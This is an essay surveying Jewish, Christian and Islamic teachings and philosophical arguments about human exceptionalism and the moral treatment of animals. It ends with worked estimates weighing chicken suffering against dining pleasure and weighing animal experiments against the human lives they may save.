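In Genesis 9:2-4, God tells Noah after the flood that animals will fear people and that people may now eat them, though not with their blood. Abraham Isaac Kook, chief rabbi of Palestine under British rule, took this as a temporary concession to human weakness and expected people to give up meat in a better age. The Bible gives his reading some support, because God sent the flood after human violence had filled the earth, and Isaiah 11 describes a future in which lions eat straw. The thirteenth-century Spanish rabbi Nachmanides argued instead that the animals survived only for Noah's sake, and that his descendants could therefore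 eat them. But he also thought God had withheld meat at first because animals are somewhat like rational beings, in that they seek what is good for them and flee from pain and death.

Kook's reading fits the order of events, but God sets no time limit on the permission, and later biblical laws assume that people will eat meat. Christians have a further difficulty in holding that eating an animal is always wrong, because Jesus eats fish after his resurrection in Luke 24.

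In Genesis 9:9-17, God makes a covenant with Noah, his descendants and every living creature, promising never again to destroy the earth by flood. He has let people eat animals a few verses earlier, so the covenant cannot mean that nobody may kill them. Still, it suggests that God cares about animals for their own sake. Someone could reply that he preserves them for people's benefit, as a farmer protects a herd, but that would not explain why he makes the promise to the animals as well as to people.

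Later laws protect working animals. Deuteronomy 25:4 forbids farmers to muzzle an ox while it treads out grain, so it can eat as it works. Exodus 23:12 requires people to stop work every seventh day so that their ox and donkey can rest. In 1 Corinthians 9:9, Paul asks whether God is concerned about oxen, and he uses the muzzling law to argue that preachers deserve support. However, his comparison works best if a working ox also deserves a share of the grain.

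### Aquinas on what animals are for

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas gave the most influential argument that God made animals for human use. In *Of God and His Creatures*, an English version of his *Summa Contra Gentiles*, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Rational creatures control their own acts. Other creatures act as something else moves them, like tools.
2. People look after a tool for the sake of whoever uses it.
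3. The final goal of the universe is God, and only rational creatures can reach him, by knowing and loving him.
4. So God provides for rational creatures for their own sake and for all other creatures for the sake of rational ones.
5. So people do no injustice when they kill animals or use them in any other way.

Aquinas compares creation to an army. Only the soldiers can win the victory, so the grooms and armourers are there only for the soldiers' sake. One objection is that a groom does not himself exist for the soldiers, even though his job does, and a general who whipped him for fun would wrong him. God could likewise give animals a useful place in creation and still care about them for their own sake.

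Aquinas adds an argument from Aristotle in *Whether it is unlawful to kill any living thing?*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*. He argues that plants exist for animals and animals for people, and that it is no sin to use a thing for its purpose. He does count killing a neighbour's ox as a sin, but as theft from the neighbour rather than a wrong to the ox.

Aquinas suggests three reasons why the Bible forbids some cruelty to animals. Cruel habits may spread to the treatment of people, harming an animal may cost somebody money, or the law may have a symbolic meaning. In another article, *Whether there was any reasonable cause for the ceremonial observances?*, he accepts that animals feel pain and that people can pity them. He says that people who practise this pity are readier to pity other people, so God told the Israelites not to muzzle the ox or take a mother bird with her young. But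 he also says that, as far as reason is concerned, it does not matter how people behave towards animals, because God has put everything under human power. Kant later took a similar view of cruelty.

This explanation may be partly true, but it does not fit every law. In Exodus 23:12, the reasons for the day off include rest for animals and refreshment for servants and foreigners. If the foreigner's refreshment matters for his own sake, it is odd to say that the ox's rest matters only for its effect on the owner's character.

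In *Aquinas' Inconsistency on the Nature and the Treatment of Animals*, Judith Barad finds a conflict between Aquinas's account of what animals are and his view of how people may treat them. Aquinas ranks creatures by how closely they resemble God, placing animals above plants and plants above stones. He also thinks that higher animals can remember, learn and pursue goals they have some knowledge of, and to that extent he calls their behaviour voluntary. Barad argues that if humans deserve better treatment because of their higher rank, animals deserve better treatment than mere things.

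Aquinas could answer that only a rational nature gives a creature a claim to be treated as an end, so everything below it is available for use whatever its rank. That is consistent, but it relies heavily on his comparison of animals to tools, which fits dogs poorly because, unlike tools, they can feel. He discusses a hound that follows a stag to a place where three paths meet, finds no scent on two of them and takes the third without sniffing. Aquinas denies that the hound reasons. According to *Not a Not-Animal* (Clough, 2013), he says that God's reason moves it, much as an archer moves an arrow.

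### What changed in Catholic teaching

The *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, the official summary of Catholic doctrine, keeps part of Aquinas's view. Paragraph 2415 says that animals, like plants and minerals, are by nature "destined for the common good of past, present, and future humanity". But it also says that human dominion is not absolute. That dominion is limited by concern for other people, including future generations, and requires respect for the integrity of creation.

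Paragraph 2416 of the Catechism, which Catholic Review quotes in an answer to a reader, says that animals are God's creatures and give him glory simply by existing, and concludes that "men owe them kindness." Aquinas gave other reasons for being kind to animals. Here the duty follows from animals' relationship to God, and people seem to owe it to the animals themselves.

The Catechism accepts using animals for food, clothing, work and leisure, and within reasonable limits for experiments that help to save human lives. Paragraph 2418 says it is "contrary to human dignity to cause animals to suffer or die needlessly", and that people should not spend on animals money that should go first to relieving human misery. The appeal to human dignity sounds more like Aquinas, since it explains why cruelty is wrong by looking at the person who commits it. Paragraph 339, by contrast, says that each creature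 has its own goodness, which people must respect.

*Laudato Si*, Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment, develops this second idea. In paragraph 67 he rejects the claim that dominion justifies "absolute domination over other creatures", and reads Genesis 1 together with Genesis 2:15, where God puts Adam in the garden to till and keep it, meaning to cultivate and protect it. Paragraph 68 cites the laws about the mother bird and the day of rest as evidence that the Bible does not allow people to ignore other creatures. In paragraph 69 Francis writes that other living beings "have a value of their own in God's eyes", and that the Church no longer simply says they are wholly subordinate to human good.

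The change is mainly in the reason for the duty. If a fully automated slaughterhouse killed pigs painfully where nobody saw or heard them, no worker would become callous and no owner would lose money, so Aquinas's usual reasons against cruelty would hardly apply. But if pigs have value of their own, their suffering would still count against the slaughterhouse. Francis also keeps the older argument and warns that people who mistreat animals will soon treat one another the same way.

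The rules for using animals have changed much less. Catholic Review says its readers may be vegetarians but the Church does not require it, and Francis says little about farms. A Catholic who objects to factory farming therefore has to argue from the word "needlessly" in the Catechism, which does not say how much need is enough.

### Did Christianity license the exploitation of nature?

Francis was answering a charge that the American historian Lynn White made famous in *The Historical Roots of Our Ecologic Crisis* (1967). White called Western Christianity "the most anthropocentric religion the world has seen", meaning the most centred on human beings. In his account, pagans believed that every tree and stream had its own spirit, which people had to placate before cutting down the tree or damming the stream. Christians ended this belief and taught that God had planned creation for human benefit,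 so people could exploit nature without worrying about its feelings.

White, a historian of medieval technology, linked this belief to machines. From about the seventh century, farmers in northern Europe used a heavy plough that turned the soil over and could need eight oxen. Few families owned that many, so peasants pooled their animals and divided land according to what each contributed rather than what each needed. White thought this changed people's relation to the soil. He also noted that Frankish calendars from shortly before 830 began to show people ploughing, chopping trees and butchering pigs, where older calendars had shown the months as passive figures. He concluded that science and technology would not solve the ecological crisis until people found a new religion or rethought their old one. White, himself a Christian, proposed Francis of Assisi, who preached to birds, as a patron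 saint for ecologists.

Pope Francis replies that anyone who finds a licence to exploit nature in Genesis has misread it. He may be right, but White's claim was about what Christians believed and did, and a misreading can still have large effects. Francis concedes that Christians have sometimes interpreted the Bible incorrectly.

Historians have made more damaging objections to White's argument. Jeremy Cohen, who traced Jewish and Christian readings of Genesis 1:28 up to the Reformation in *"Be Fertile and Increase, Fill the Earth and Master It"* (1989), found that readers rarely took the verse as permission to exploit the natural world. They were often more interested in what it implied about sex, marriage and God's covenant. Peter Harrison argued in *Subduing the Earth* (1999) that the verse became a programme for mastering nature only in the seventeenth century, when readers turned away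 from allegory and supporters of the new science hoped to recover the control that Adam had lost. If Harrison is right, the Bible did help to justify exploitation, but only long after the introduction of the ploughs White describes.

Comparison with other cultures also weakens White's thesis, because people have cleared forests without the influence of Genesis. The geographer Yi-Fu Tuan pointed out in 1968 that the Chinese cleared vast forests despite Taoist and Buddhist ideals of harmony with nature.

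David Clough, a British theologian who campaigns for animals, traces some of the human-centred ideas to Stoic philosophers, who taught that people share reason with the gods and that everything without reason exists for those who have it. In the second century, the pagan Celsus argued that the world was made as much for animals as for people, and cited ants that help one another with their burdens. The Christian theologian Origen answered him in the third century with standard Stoic arguments. The Stoic origin of these ideas removes some of the blame from the Bible, but the Church is still responsible because theologians kept teaching them as Christian doctrine for centuries.

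White's thesis is therefore weak as an explanation of environmental damage but stronger as a claim about what Christian teaching permitted. Aquinas said that people may use animals in any way without injustice, and few Catholic theologians challenged him until recently. The Laudato Si' Action Platform's *Inviting the Animals In* quotes two theologians who recalled in 2014 that many of their colleagues had dismissed or ridiculed serious theological work on animals only five years earlier.

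### Primatt and Linzey

Some Christians had defended animals much earlier. Humphry Primatt, an Anglican clergyman, published *A Dissertation on the Duty of Mercy and Sin of Cruelty to Brute Animals* in 1776, thirteen years before Bentham's question about whether animals can suffer appeared in print. Primatt wrote that "pain is pain, whether it be inflicted on man or on beast". He argued that just as a white man has no right to tyrannise over a black man because of his colour, a human being has no right to torment an animal because of its shape.

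Primatt accepted that human beings rank above animals, but he thought their rank made cruelty worse, because God is merciful to those below him and people should imitate him. He also based an argument against cruelty on the belief, held by many Christians, that animals have no life after death. If that is true, he replied, God will never compensate an animal for what it suffers here, so an injury to it is beyond repair.

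His argument needs only two premises, that God is merciful and that animals feel pain, and most Christians accept both. It rules out tormenting animals but does not show that killing them painlessly is wrong.

Andrew Linzey, an Anglican priest, goes further in *Christianity and the Rights of Animals* (1987) and *Animal Theology* (1994). He bases animals' rights on the right of their Creator:

1. God made animals, gave them life by his Spirit and values them.
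2. A creator has a right to have others treat his creatures as he wishes.
3. So people who abuse animals violate God's right.
4. To say that animals have rights is to describe what people owe to God in their treatment of them.

Linzey calls these "theos-rights", from the Greek word for God. These rights do not depend on intelligence, so they avoid the problem of species overlap. He also reinterprets dominion through the example of Jesus, who used his power to serve. He thinks that if humans are superior to other animals, they should make sacrifices for those animals rather than sacrifice them.

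The theory has the same problem as Wolterstorff's attachment account, since it seems to imply that someone who beats a dog wrongs God, not the dog. Linzey can answer that God values the dog for its own sake, so the dog's good matters as well as God's wishes. But then the dog's good seems to give even someone who does not believe in God a reason not to beat it.

A traditional Christian will object instead to Linzey's inference about God's wishes, arguing that God may let people eat the animals that belong to him and does so in Genesis 9. Linzey, like Kook, regards that permission as a concession to a fallen world. Linzey's case for vegetarianism therefore depends more on this reading of Genesis 9 than on the Creator's right.

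### Clough and his critics

Clough criticizes the habit of defining human beings by what separates them from animals. Aristotle, for example, looked for the function of human beings in something only they can do, and settled on reason. Clough compares this to deciding that a red hammer's function is to be red because that distinguishes it from a blue one, when both hammers are for hitting things. Likewise, the main purpose of human beings may be something they share with other creatures, such as glorifying God.

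Clough thinks this habit has also made Christian doctrine depend on shaky claims about animals. Descartes denied that animals have minds partly because he feared that people who thought their souls were like those of flies and ants would expect nothing after death. Clough replies with evidence that crows make tools and sheep recognise hundreds of faces. He says Christians should start from what God asks of human beings, which would be the same however intelligent other animals proved to be.

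Ballard based a theory of human dignity on God's becoming human in Jesus, which may seem to show that human beings are special. Clough argues that Christians should not infer from this that God ranks human beings above other species. God also became male, Jewish and a resident of first-century Galilee, Clough says, and most Christians do not infer that God ranks men above women. Clough also cites Colossians 1:20, which says that God reconciles all things to himself through Christ.

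Four theologians criticised Clough's book *On Animals* in the journal *Zygon*. Fergusson (2014), in *God, Christ, and Animals*, asks whether God could just as well have become a crocodile. Nobody would then have known that God had saved them, and the history of Israel would have played no part. Clough (2014), in *On Thinking Theologically about Animals*, agrees that a crocodile Christ is absurd. But he says it would be equally absurd if Jesus had been a hermit on a remote island, or had lived before human beings had language, and nobody concludes from this that God prefers people who live in populated areas.

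This is a good answer to the claim that the incarnation proves human superiority. But it also suggests that God became human because only humans could understand and pass on the message, which gives them a special role, even if not a higher worth.

David Fergusson's other objection is harder to answer. Christians describe God as having intelligence, purposes and a will, as persons do, so persons seem to resemble God more than worms do. Clough warns against taking such language too literally and says that human agency may be more like a tree's than like God's. But the less literally Christians take this language, the less they say about God when they call him loving or wise.

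Webb (2014), in *Toward a Weak Anthropocentrism*, proposes a compromise in which human beings come first in a graded order of creatures that all share in God's life, but are not the centre of creation. He fears that putting everything except God on one level will leave animals looking like mere matter beside human souls. Clough replies that souls and angels are also creatures, so they belong in the same category as worms. He adds that it is no healthier for people to compare their importance to God with that of other species than with that of their neighbours. But Jesus made such a comparison when he told his followers they were worth more than many sparrows. Carter (2014), in *The Imago Dei as the Mind of Jesus Christ*, notes that Clough accepts in his own book that sayings like this rule out complete equality between species.

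Christopher Carter supports animal rights but thinks only human beings bear God's image, because only they can learn to have a mind like Christ's. Clough objects that people with less cognitive ability would then bear less of it. Carter also worries about calling human beings "creatures", because White Christians treated Black people as less than human for centuries, and Black Americans fought and died to have their full humanity recognized. Clough accepts that this history matters and that some Christians may need time before such language makes sense to them, but he denies that any group gains in the end from pretending that human beings are not animals. Carter's worry about how to speak to people is compatible with Clough's claim that human beings are animals.

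Margaret Adam's criticism is the most useful for deciding what Christians owe to animals. In *The Particularity of Animals and of Jesus Christ*, Adam (2014) argues that animals need not bear God's image for God to love and save them, or for people to have duties to them. God can treat creatures differently and still be generous to each. Clough answers that the Bible compares God to a lion and a hen, and Christ to a lamb. But the Psalms also call God a rock, and few people infer that rocks bear his image. Adam's view lets Christians keep human exceptionalism and still condemn much of what people do to animals. Clough can reply that people have usually used belief in human superiority to excuse such treatment. That is a reason to be cautious about the belief, but it does not show that the belief is false.

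### Are animals persons?

The same dispute reached a wider Catholic audience in 2026. In U.S. Catholic's *Are animals people, too?*, the theologian Daniel Horan argues that his Siberian husky, Rahner, is a person because she has her own preferences, including which path to take on a walk, and nobody who knew her would mistake her for another dog. Horan asks Catholics to recognise that animals have dignity apart from their usefulness, to judge their abilities on their own terms, and to treat them as subjects with desires and fears. He does not think an earthworm and a child are equally valuable.

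Horan correctly notes that Genesis 1 does not say that only humans bear God's image. But Genesis 9:6 forbids killing people because they bear it, just after God has allowed people to kill animals. That reason would make little sense if animals bore it too. The covenant with every living creature, which Horan also cites, supports him better. His conclusion is less radical than it sounds, because by a person he means roughly a subject and not an object. Someone could deny that Rahner has the rational nature the Vatican requires of a person and still agree with almost everything Horan says about how to treat her.

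The magazine invited readers to respond, and Hunter (2026) reports the results in *Are animals persons, too?* Of those who responded, 70% agreed that animals have immortal souls, and 79% that a broader idea of personhood would help people treat animals more ethically. While 59% said that humans have a unique status in creation, only 45% said that humans alone bear God's image. If everyone answered both questions, at least 14% believed in a unique human status without saying that humans alone bear the image. These readers chose to answer a survey attached to an essay on one side of the question, so the figures are weak evidence of what Catholics in general believe.

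That November, Michał Chaberek, a Polish Dominican priest, defended the traditional view. *Kim jest człowiek w świecie zwierząt?* ("Who is man in the world of animals?") (Chaberek, 2026) begins with Peter's vision in Acts 10, where a sheet full of animals comes down from heaven and a voice tells Peter to kill and eat. Chaberek concludes that people have a God-given right to eat animals, and that restricting this right out of compassion for animals or concern for the planet opposes God's will.

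Peter's vision counts against a Christian who thinks that eating meat is always wrong. But a few verses later, Peter explains it as a lesson that he must not call any human being unclean. And permission to do something does not imply a duty to do it or a right to do it by any method. Chaberek also says that God allowed people to eat animals from the beginning, citing Abel's sacrifices. But Genesis 1 mentions only plants as food, and Aquinas, a fellow Dominican, thought that people seem to have begun eating meat after the flood.

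Chaberek's second argument is about evolution. If one man kills his father and another kills an unrelated neighbour, both are murderers because their victims were human, regardless of how closely they were related to their killers. But if all living things share an ancestor, people and snails are distant cousins. Chaberek argues that there are then no fixed natures, only degrees of kinship, and so no fundamental difference between killing a man and killing a snail.

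The example of the two murders helps Chaberek's opponents. If kinship is not what makes killing a man wrong, discovering that snails are our relatives changes nothing. The moral difference depends on what men and snails are like, and evolution does not make them alike. Latin turned into Italian so gradually that nobody can name the year it happened, but they are still different languages. Chaberek could answer that protecting every human being equally requires a sharp boundary, not just a large difference. Justifying equal protection is a real problem for some secular theories, but the problem comes from overlap between species and would remain if Darwin had been wrong.

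### Jewish law and Maimonides

Jewish law calls the duty that Christians debate *tza'ar ba'alei chayim*, literally "the suffering of living creatures". The rabbis in the Talmud, the main collection of rabbinic discussion, connect it with the command in Exodus 23:5 to help a donkey that has collapsed under its load, even if it belongs to an enemy. They disagree about whether the duty comes from the Bible or from later rabbis, but it affects practice either way. For example, if an animal falls into a water channel on the sabbath, its owner may put cushions under it to help it climb out, although a rabbinic rule would normally forbid using cushions this way.

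The duty has limits. In the sixteenth century, Moses Isserles of Kraków ruled that people may cause animals pain for medical or other human needs, but he added that people avoid plucking feathers from live geese because it is cruel.

A story in the Talmud combines the belief that animals are for human use with a duty to show them pity. A calf on its way to slaughter hid its head in the robe of Rabbi Judah the Prince and cried. "Go," he told it, "for this you were created." Because he had shown no pity, he suffered years of pain, which ended only when he stopped his maid from sweeping away some young weasels. Nobody in the story denies that people may slaughter calves, but Judah was wrong to think that this settled how he should respond to the calf.

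The philosopher Moses Maimonides, who died in Egypt in 1204, denied that everything exists for human beings. In his *Guide of the Perplexed* (III.13), he argues that God willed each creature for its own sake. In Genesis, God calls the things he makes good before any human being exists to use them. Maimonides reads the verse about dominion over animals as a description of human nature, not as a statement of what animals are for. People benefit from much of creation, but those who infer that it exists for them are like citizens who think the king's purpose is to keep burglars out of their houses.

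Aquinas knew the *Guide* and cites "Rabbi Moses" in his discussion of the laws about food, but the two men disagree about the mother bird. Maimonides says (III.48) that people must send her away because she suffers when she sees her young taken. He thinks a mother's love comes from imagination, not reason, so in this respect the bird's pain is no different from a human mother's. He also says elsewhere in the *Guide* that the ban on causing animals pain keeps people from becoming cruel, but unlike Aquinas, he does not conclude from this that the animal's own pain is irrelevant.

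Maimonides still allowed people to eat meat, which he considered a natural food, and he thought the rules of slaughter were meant to ensure an easy death. So even someone who rejects Aquinas's account of what animals are for can agree with him that people may eat them. The claim that animals exist for their own sake doesn't settle whether people may kill them, which needs a separate argument.

### Vicegerents or successors?

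In the Qur'an (2:30), God tells the angels that he is placing a *khalifa* on earth, and they ask why he would choose someone who will cause corruption and shed blood. Many modern Muslims translate the word as "vicegerent", meaning God's deputy. On this reading, humans have authority over other creatures but must answer to God for how they use it. According to other verses, God created livestock to provide warmth, food and transport (16:5-8) and has preferred the children of Adam to many of his creatures (17:70).

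The scholar Sarra Tlili challenges the usual interpretation in *Animals in the Qur'an* (2012), where she compares the text with four classical commentaries. She argues that *khalifa* originally meant a successor to earlier inhabitants of the earth, and that the idea of a deputy set over nature came later. The Qur'an also says that God has made animals serve people, but it says the same of the sun and moon, which nobody owns. On her reading, the Qur'an puts God rather than humanity at the centre, and creatures have standing before him through their obedience, which animals show and people often do not.

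The strongest evidence for Tlili's view is the verse that calls animals and birds "communities like you" and says that they will be gathered to their Lord (6:38). The Qur'an also says that birds know their own prayers (24:41). In sayings that Muslims attribute to Muhammad, God punishes a woman for locking up a cat until it starved, and forgives a sinner for giving water to a thirsty dog. Tlili does not deny that the Qur'an lets people ride and eat animals. If she is right, people may do so because God permits it, not because animals are worth less than humans.

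Her case is stronger against the claim that animals exist only for people than against the claim that people rank higher. The verse about God's preference for the children of Adam is hard to reconcile with her view, although it says God preferred them to "many" creatures, not all. Even the usual translation, which calls humans deputies, gives little support for exploiting animals, because a deputy who ruins his master's property has betrayed him.

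### The animals' lawsuit

Muslim writers had presented this argument as a trial a thousand years earlier. The Brethren of Purity, a secretive group of philosophers in tenth-century Basra, wrote a fable known in English as *The Case of the Animals versus Man Before the King of the Jinn*. A storm drives a ship onto an island where animals live in peace under the king of the jinn, the unseen spirits of Islamic tradition. When the passengers start catching the animals and putting them to work, claiming that they are runaway slaves, the animals bring a case against them before the king.

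The humans begin by quoting the verses of scripture about livestock. The mule, speaking for the animals, replies that those verses describe God's gifts and do not mention masters and slaves. It adds that God made the sun and moon serve people too. The humans then point to their upright posture and well-proportioned bodies, and mock the shapes of other species. The animals answer that God gave each creature the body it needs, so mocking their bodies means mocking God.

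Next the humans argue from their own behaviour: they buy, sell, feed and shelter animals, as masters do with slaves. The animals reply that Persians and Greeks also enslave one another after a victory, which does not prove that the victors are masters by nature. They add that people feed their animals for fear of losing what they paid for them. The animals then describe beatings, heavy loads and slaughter. The pig complains that it does not know whom to thank, because some people curse it and others eat it with relish.

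The humans then cite their achievements, such as crafts, government and science. The animals answer that bees build perfect six-sided cells without ruler or compass and obey their leader better than people do. They add that humans need doctors because they overeat, and judges because they cheat. The animals get the better of almost every exchange in the fable.

Finally, a man from Mecca and Medina says that God has promised humans resurrection and eternal life in paradise. The nightingale points out that God has also threatened them with hell. The man replies that either way people will live for ever, and that there are prophets and saints among them. The animals have no answer to this, and the king rules that they must remain subject to humans.

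The ending is a weak defence of what the passengers did. Only some people are saints, and it is unclear why everyone else should share their privilege, just as it is unclear why every human being should share Shakespeare's merit. Eternal life also doesn't explain why a creature that has it may overload one that doesn't. In *All Animals Are Equal, or Are They?* (2014), Tlili argues that the animals' speeches draw on the Qur'an, while the verdict comes from the Brethren's own philosophy, which ranked all creatures, with humans above animals.

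## Whether higher human worth justifies harming animals

Suppose that human beings do have a higher worth than any other animal, whether it comes from God or from something in human nature. It still does not follow that people may cage animals, eat them or experiment on them. A general outranks a private, but an army surgeon who gave the general more morphine for the same wound would have misunderstood what rank is for. To get from higher worth to permission, a defender of human exceptionalism needs a further claim about what higher worth allows. People often slide between three such claims:

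1. Human interests always come first, so any human interest, however small, outweighs any animal interest.
2. Human interests count for more, so a human interest outweighs a similar animal interest but can lose to a much larger one.
3. Only humans have rights, so nobody may sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others, but people may sacrifice an animal if enough good comes of it.

The first claim would permit nearly everything people now do to animals, and some things they have given up. Crowds once burned cats for entertainment. Enjoyment is a human interest, so anyone who thinks the crowds did wrong must reject this claim. The second claim permits harm only when people have enough to gain, so what it permits depends largely on how much more humans count than animals. The third doesn't settle how much more humans count. Someone could believe that only humans have rights and also that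 a pig's pain matters as much as the same pain in a person.

Some people appeal to the food chain instead. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* describes their reasoning that a species that regularly eats another is higher than it, so using the lower species is natural and needs no moral justification. Human exceptionalists should be wary of this defence because it bases its standard for human conduct on how animals behave.

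### Nozick's two moralities

The American philosopher Robert Nozick summed up the third claim as "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people" in *Constraints and Animals*, an extract from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). On this view, people may use or sacrifice an animal only if the total benefit is greater than the loss they inflict, and the animal's happiness and suffering count fully in that total. Nobody may sacrifice a human being for others, even for a greater benefit.

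Higher human worth justifies much less harm to animals than it seems to. Nozick imagines someone who enjoys swinging a baseball bat, but the only place to swing it is in front of a cow, whose skull the bat will smash. The batter takes no pleasure in smashing the skull, and he could touch his toes instead, but that would be less fun. Nozick asks what principle would forbid the swing and still let people kill animals because meat tastes better than the alternatives. Since he believed that Americans could eat just as healthily and cheaply without meat, he concluded that the extra pleasure did not justify eating it.

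A farmer might reply that the cow in the story gains nothing, whereas farm animals would never have lived if people did not eat them. Nozick answers with a couple who have reached a legal limit on children and propose to have one more and eat it at age three, arguing that the child would otherwise not exist. He holds that once the child exists, it has claims against its parents, whatever they created it for. He allows that an animal's claims may be weaker, but denies that the farmer's purpose in breeding it cancels them.

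Nozick did not hold the position in his slogan, which he called "too minimal". It forbids causing one person slight discomfort to save 10,000 animals from excruciating suffering, if that person did not cause the suffering. It may also give animals too little protection. If people gained enormously from each animal they sacrificed, the position would let them continue almost without limit. And if only felt experiences count, it is hard to say what is wrong with killing an animal painlessly and replacing it with one just as happy.

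A good way to test the slogan is to consider cases where no human interests are at stake. Kahane and Caviola (2022), in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, quote the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who thought it permissible to kill one chicken to save five. Anyone who agrees with her but hesitates to kill one healthy chimpanzee to save five others thinks some animals have protections resembling rights.

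### Kagan's ranks

Shelly Kagan defends the second claim in *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019). In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, his overview of the book, he argues that the features that make a being matter, such as its capacity to act on its own goals, come in degrees, and that a being with more of them should count for more unless something prevents it. He concludes that people outrank animals and that some animals outrank others.

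Kagan's more concrete argument concerns fairness. Many people think benefits should go first to whoever is worst off. A contented mouse has far less in its life than a poor and lonely man does. If the two had equal status, fairness would seem to require helping the mouse first, which Kagan finds absurd. He avoids this by giving the mouse a weaker claim. According to Sebo's (2019) review, which shares the book's title, *How to Count Animals, more or less*, one formula Kagan discusses multiplies a being's well-being by its status.

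Kagan expects a workable system to have only about half a dozen ranks, because people would constantly make mistakes applying a finer one. As an illustration, he puts great apes, whales and squid just below persons, followed by dogs and pigs, then cows and rabbits, then fish and most birds, and finally insects. The broad ranks also let him treat ordinary adults as equals despite their different abilities.

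They are less reassuring for people with profound cognitive impairments. Kagan thinks such people may have a lower status, though the fact that they could have been persons would raise it. He adds that the best rules might still give many of them the same status as everyone else, because others could not reliably identify exceptions or bring themselves to treat them worse. This would protect them for the wrong reason, since their status should not depend on whether other people can bear to mistreat them.

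Jeff Sebo rejects the ranking altogether. He distrusts the intuitions behind it, because people underestimate animals' minds and would have to change nearly everything about their lives if animals counted equally. He argues that deliberately rounding up animals' status would not solve the problem, since the same bias would affect how far people rounded. People may also favour humans for reasons unrelated to status, such as knowing better how to help them. *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*, a review essay on the book, disputes its premises that moral standing ultimately rests on agency and that giving all animals equal status would demand too much of people.

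Sebo's warning is a good reason to distrust convenient judgements about meat. It is less damaging to Kagan's argument about the mouse and the lonely man, since few people benefit from thinking that the man should come first. Kagan does not use the ranking to excuse how people now treat animals. He calls that treatment "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions", though he admits that his book does not argue for this in detail.

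### The price of a chicken dinner

A rough calculation shows how much lower than a human's a chicken's status would have to be to justify killing it for meat. In 2025, federally inspected plants in the United States slaughtered 9.58 billion young chickens, yielding 48.0 billion pounds of ready-to-cook meat, according to the USDA's *Poultry Slaughter 2025 Summary* (2026). That is about five pounds per bird, including bones. The National Chicken Council's *1925 to Present*, a table of industry figures, gives an average age at slaughter of 47.4 days in 2024. Assuming one bird provides ten meals, each meal takes nearly five days of a chicken's life.

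Those days contain a good deal of pain. The Welfare Footprint Institute's *The Better Chicken Commitment* estimates that switching to a slower-growing breed, along with related reforms, would spare each bird at least 33 hours of "disabling" pain, or about 66% of what a conventional bird suffers from the problems studied. A conventional bird therefore suffers about 50 hours of such pain, or five hours per meal. Our World in Data's *Adopting slower-growing breeds of chicken would reduce animal suffering significantly* explains that an animal in this much pain is continuously distressed and cannot enjoy anything. Lameness is a major cause, because the birds' muscles grow faster than the bones that support them.

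The comparison also needs assumptions about the diner's pleasure. Suppose that chicken gives a diner 20 minutes of extra pleasure compared with the best meatless meal available, and that ten minutes of this pleasure make up for one minute of disabling pain in a human. The table uses three assumed weights for the chicken's pain.

| Weight of a chicken's pain compared with a human's | Equivalent human pain per meal | Extra pleasure needed to make up for it | Extra pleasure gained | Is the meal justified? |
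|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 hours | 50 hours | 20 minutes | No |
| 1/100 | 3 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | No, but narrowly |
| 1/10,000 | 1.8 seconds | 18 seconds | 20 minutes | Yes |

The meal is justified only if the animal's suffering has less than 1/150 the weight of a human's. This threshold depends on how much pleasure is assumed to make up for pain. If one minute of pleasure made up for one minute of disabling pain, the threshold would be 1/15, and a weight of 1/100 would justify the meal. A diner can check the exchange rate by asking herself whether she would accept three minutes of continuous distress to have chicken instead of bean stew. If she would refuse, a weight of 1/100 does not justify her dinner.

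The pain estimates are uncertain too. The institute gives a range of 13 to 53 hours for the disabling pain avoided, and scaling the total in the same way moves the threshold to between 1/60 and 1/240. Rethink Priorities asked three animal welfare scientists to repeat four of the institute's estimates for chickens. The institute's figures were consistently cautious, but the scientists' answers overlapped so little that they were probably too precise. The calculation also leaves out more than 30 hours per meal of milder "hurtful" pain, the pleasures in a chicken's life, and any wrong in killing it. It assumes that buying fewer chickens leads farms to raise fewer. For a family with no other affordable source of protein, the benefit would be much larger than 20 minutes of pleasure.

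Still, a defender of intensive chicken farming needs more than the belief that humans have higher worth. On these figures, she must also believe that a chicken's pain matters less than a hundredth as much as a person's. Being made in the image of God or having a rational nature doesn't establish that ratio. She could also support higher welfare standards rather than give up chicken. SEI, an environmental research institute, reports that each extra dollar per kilogram spent on meeting a European welfare standard can spare chickens 15 to 100 hours of intense pain. If a chicken's pain matters a hundredth as much as a person's, that equals between nine minutes and an hour of human pain, so it is hard to justify not spending the dollar.

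### Experiments that may save lives

Medical research differs from a meal because human lives may depend on it and there may be no equally good substitute. Suppose an experiment will kill 200 pigs and has a 1 in 50 chance of producing a treatment that saves 500 people. On average, it saves ten human lives. If a pig's death matters a hundredth as much as a human's, the same weight at which the chicken meal was narrowly unjustified, then the pigs' deaths count as two human deaths and the experiment is comfortably justified.

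The result depends heavily on the odds of success. If they were 1 in 5,000, the experiment would save a tenth of a life on average, and it would be wrong under the same weighting. Researchers rarely know the odds. *Animal Experiments in Biomedical Research*, a history of the subject, notes that it is usually impossible to estimate in advance how many people an experiment will benefit. A famous cure therefore does not justify the next experiment, which may help no one.

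Giving human interests more weight does not explain why most defenders of animal research oppose killing one unwilling person in an experiment to save hundreds. The same weighing would allow it, and human subjects would often give more useful results. To rule it out, defenders need to claim that humans have rights. To allow the experiment on pigs, they must also deny that pigs have similar rights, contrary to Regan and Korsgaard.

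Kagan would give animals rights too, but weaker ones that a smaller benefit can override. *From Mice to Monkeys?*, an article on choosing animals for research, argues that ranked status is a shaky basis for rights. One alternative is that a creature either has moral status or lacks it, and that those with status have claims based on their needs, whatever their rank. But the article concedes that it is very hard to decide which creatures have moral status.

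### Higher worth as a reason for restraint

Some human exceptionalists think human superiority makes people's duties to animals stricter. Matthew Scully, a former speechwriter for President George W. Bush, argues in *Dominion* (2002) that people owe animals mercy because animals are "unequal and powerless before us". His argument does not depend on animals having equal worth, or even rights. A parent's power over a baby gives the parent more duties, and Scully thinks human power over animals does the same.

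*Is Your Life Worth More than a Pig's?* (2024), an essay in the Christian magazine Plough, adds that compassion for other species is distinctively human. Cats kill slowly when they are not hungry, and orcas torment seals. A farm that confines pigs in stalls too small to turn around in likewise exploits another species without regard to its suffering. The essay therefore argues that people who believe in human exceptionalism should eat less meat, buy from better farms or support laws against the worst practices. It cites a study finding that California's ban on battery cages cost the average household about 60 cents a month.

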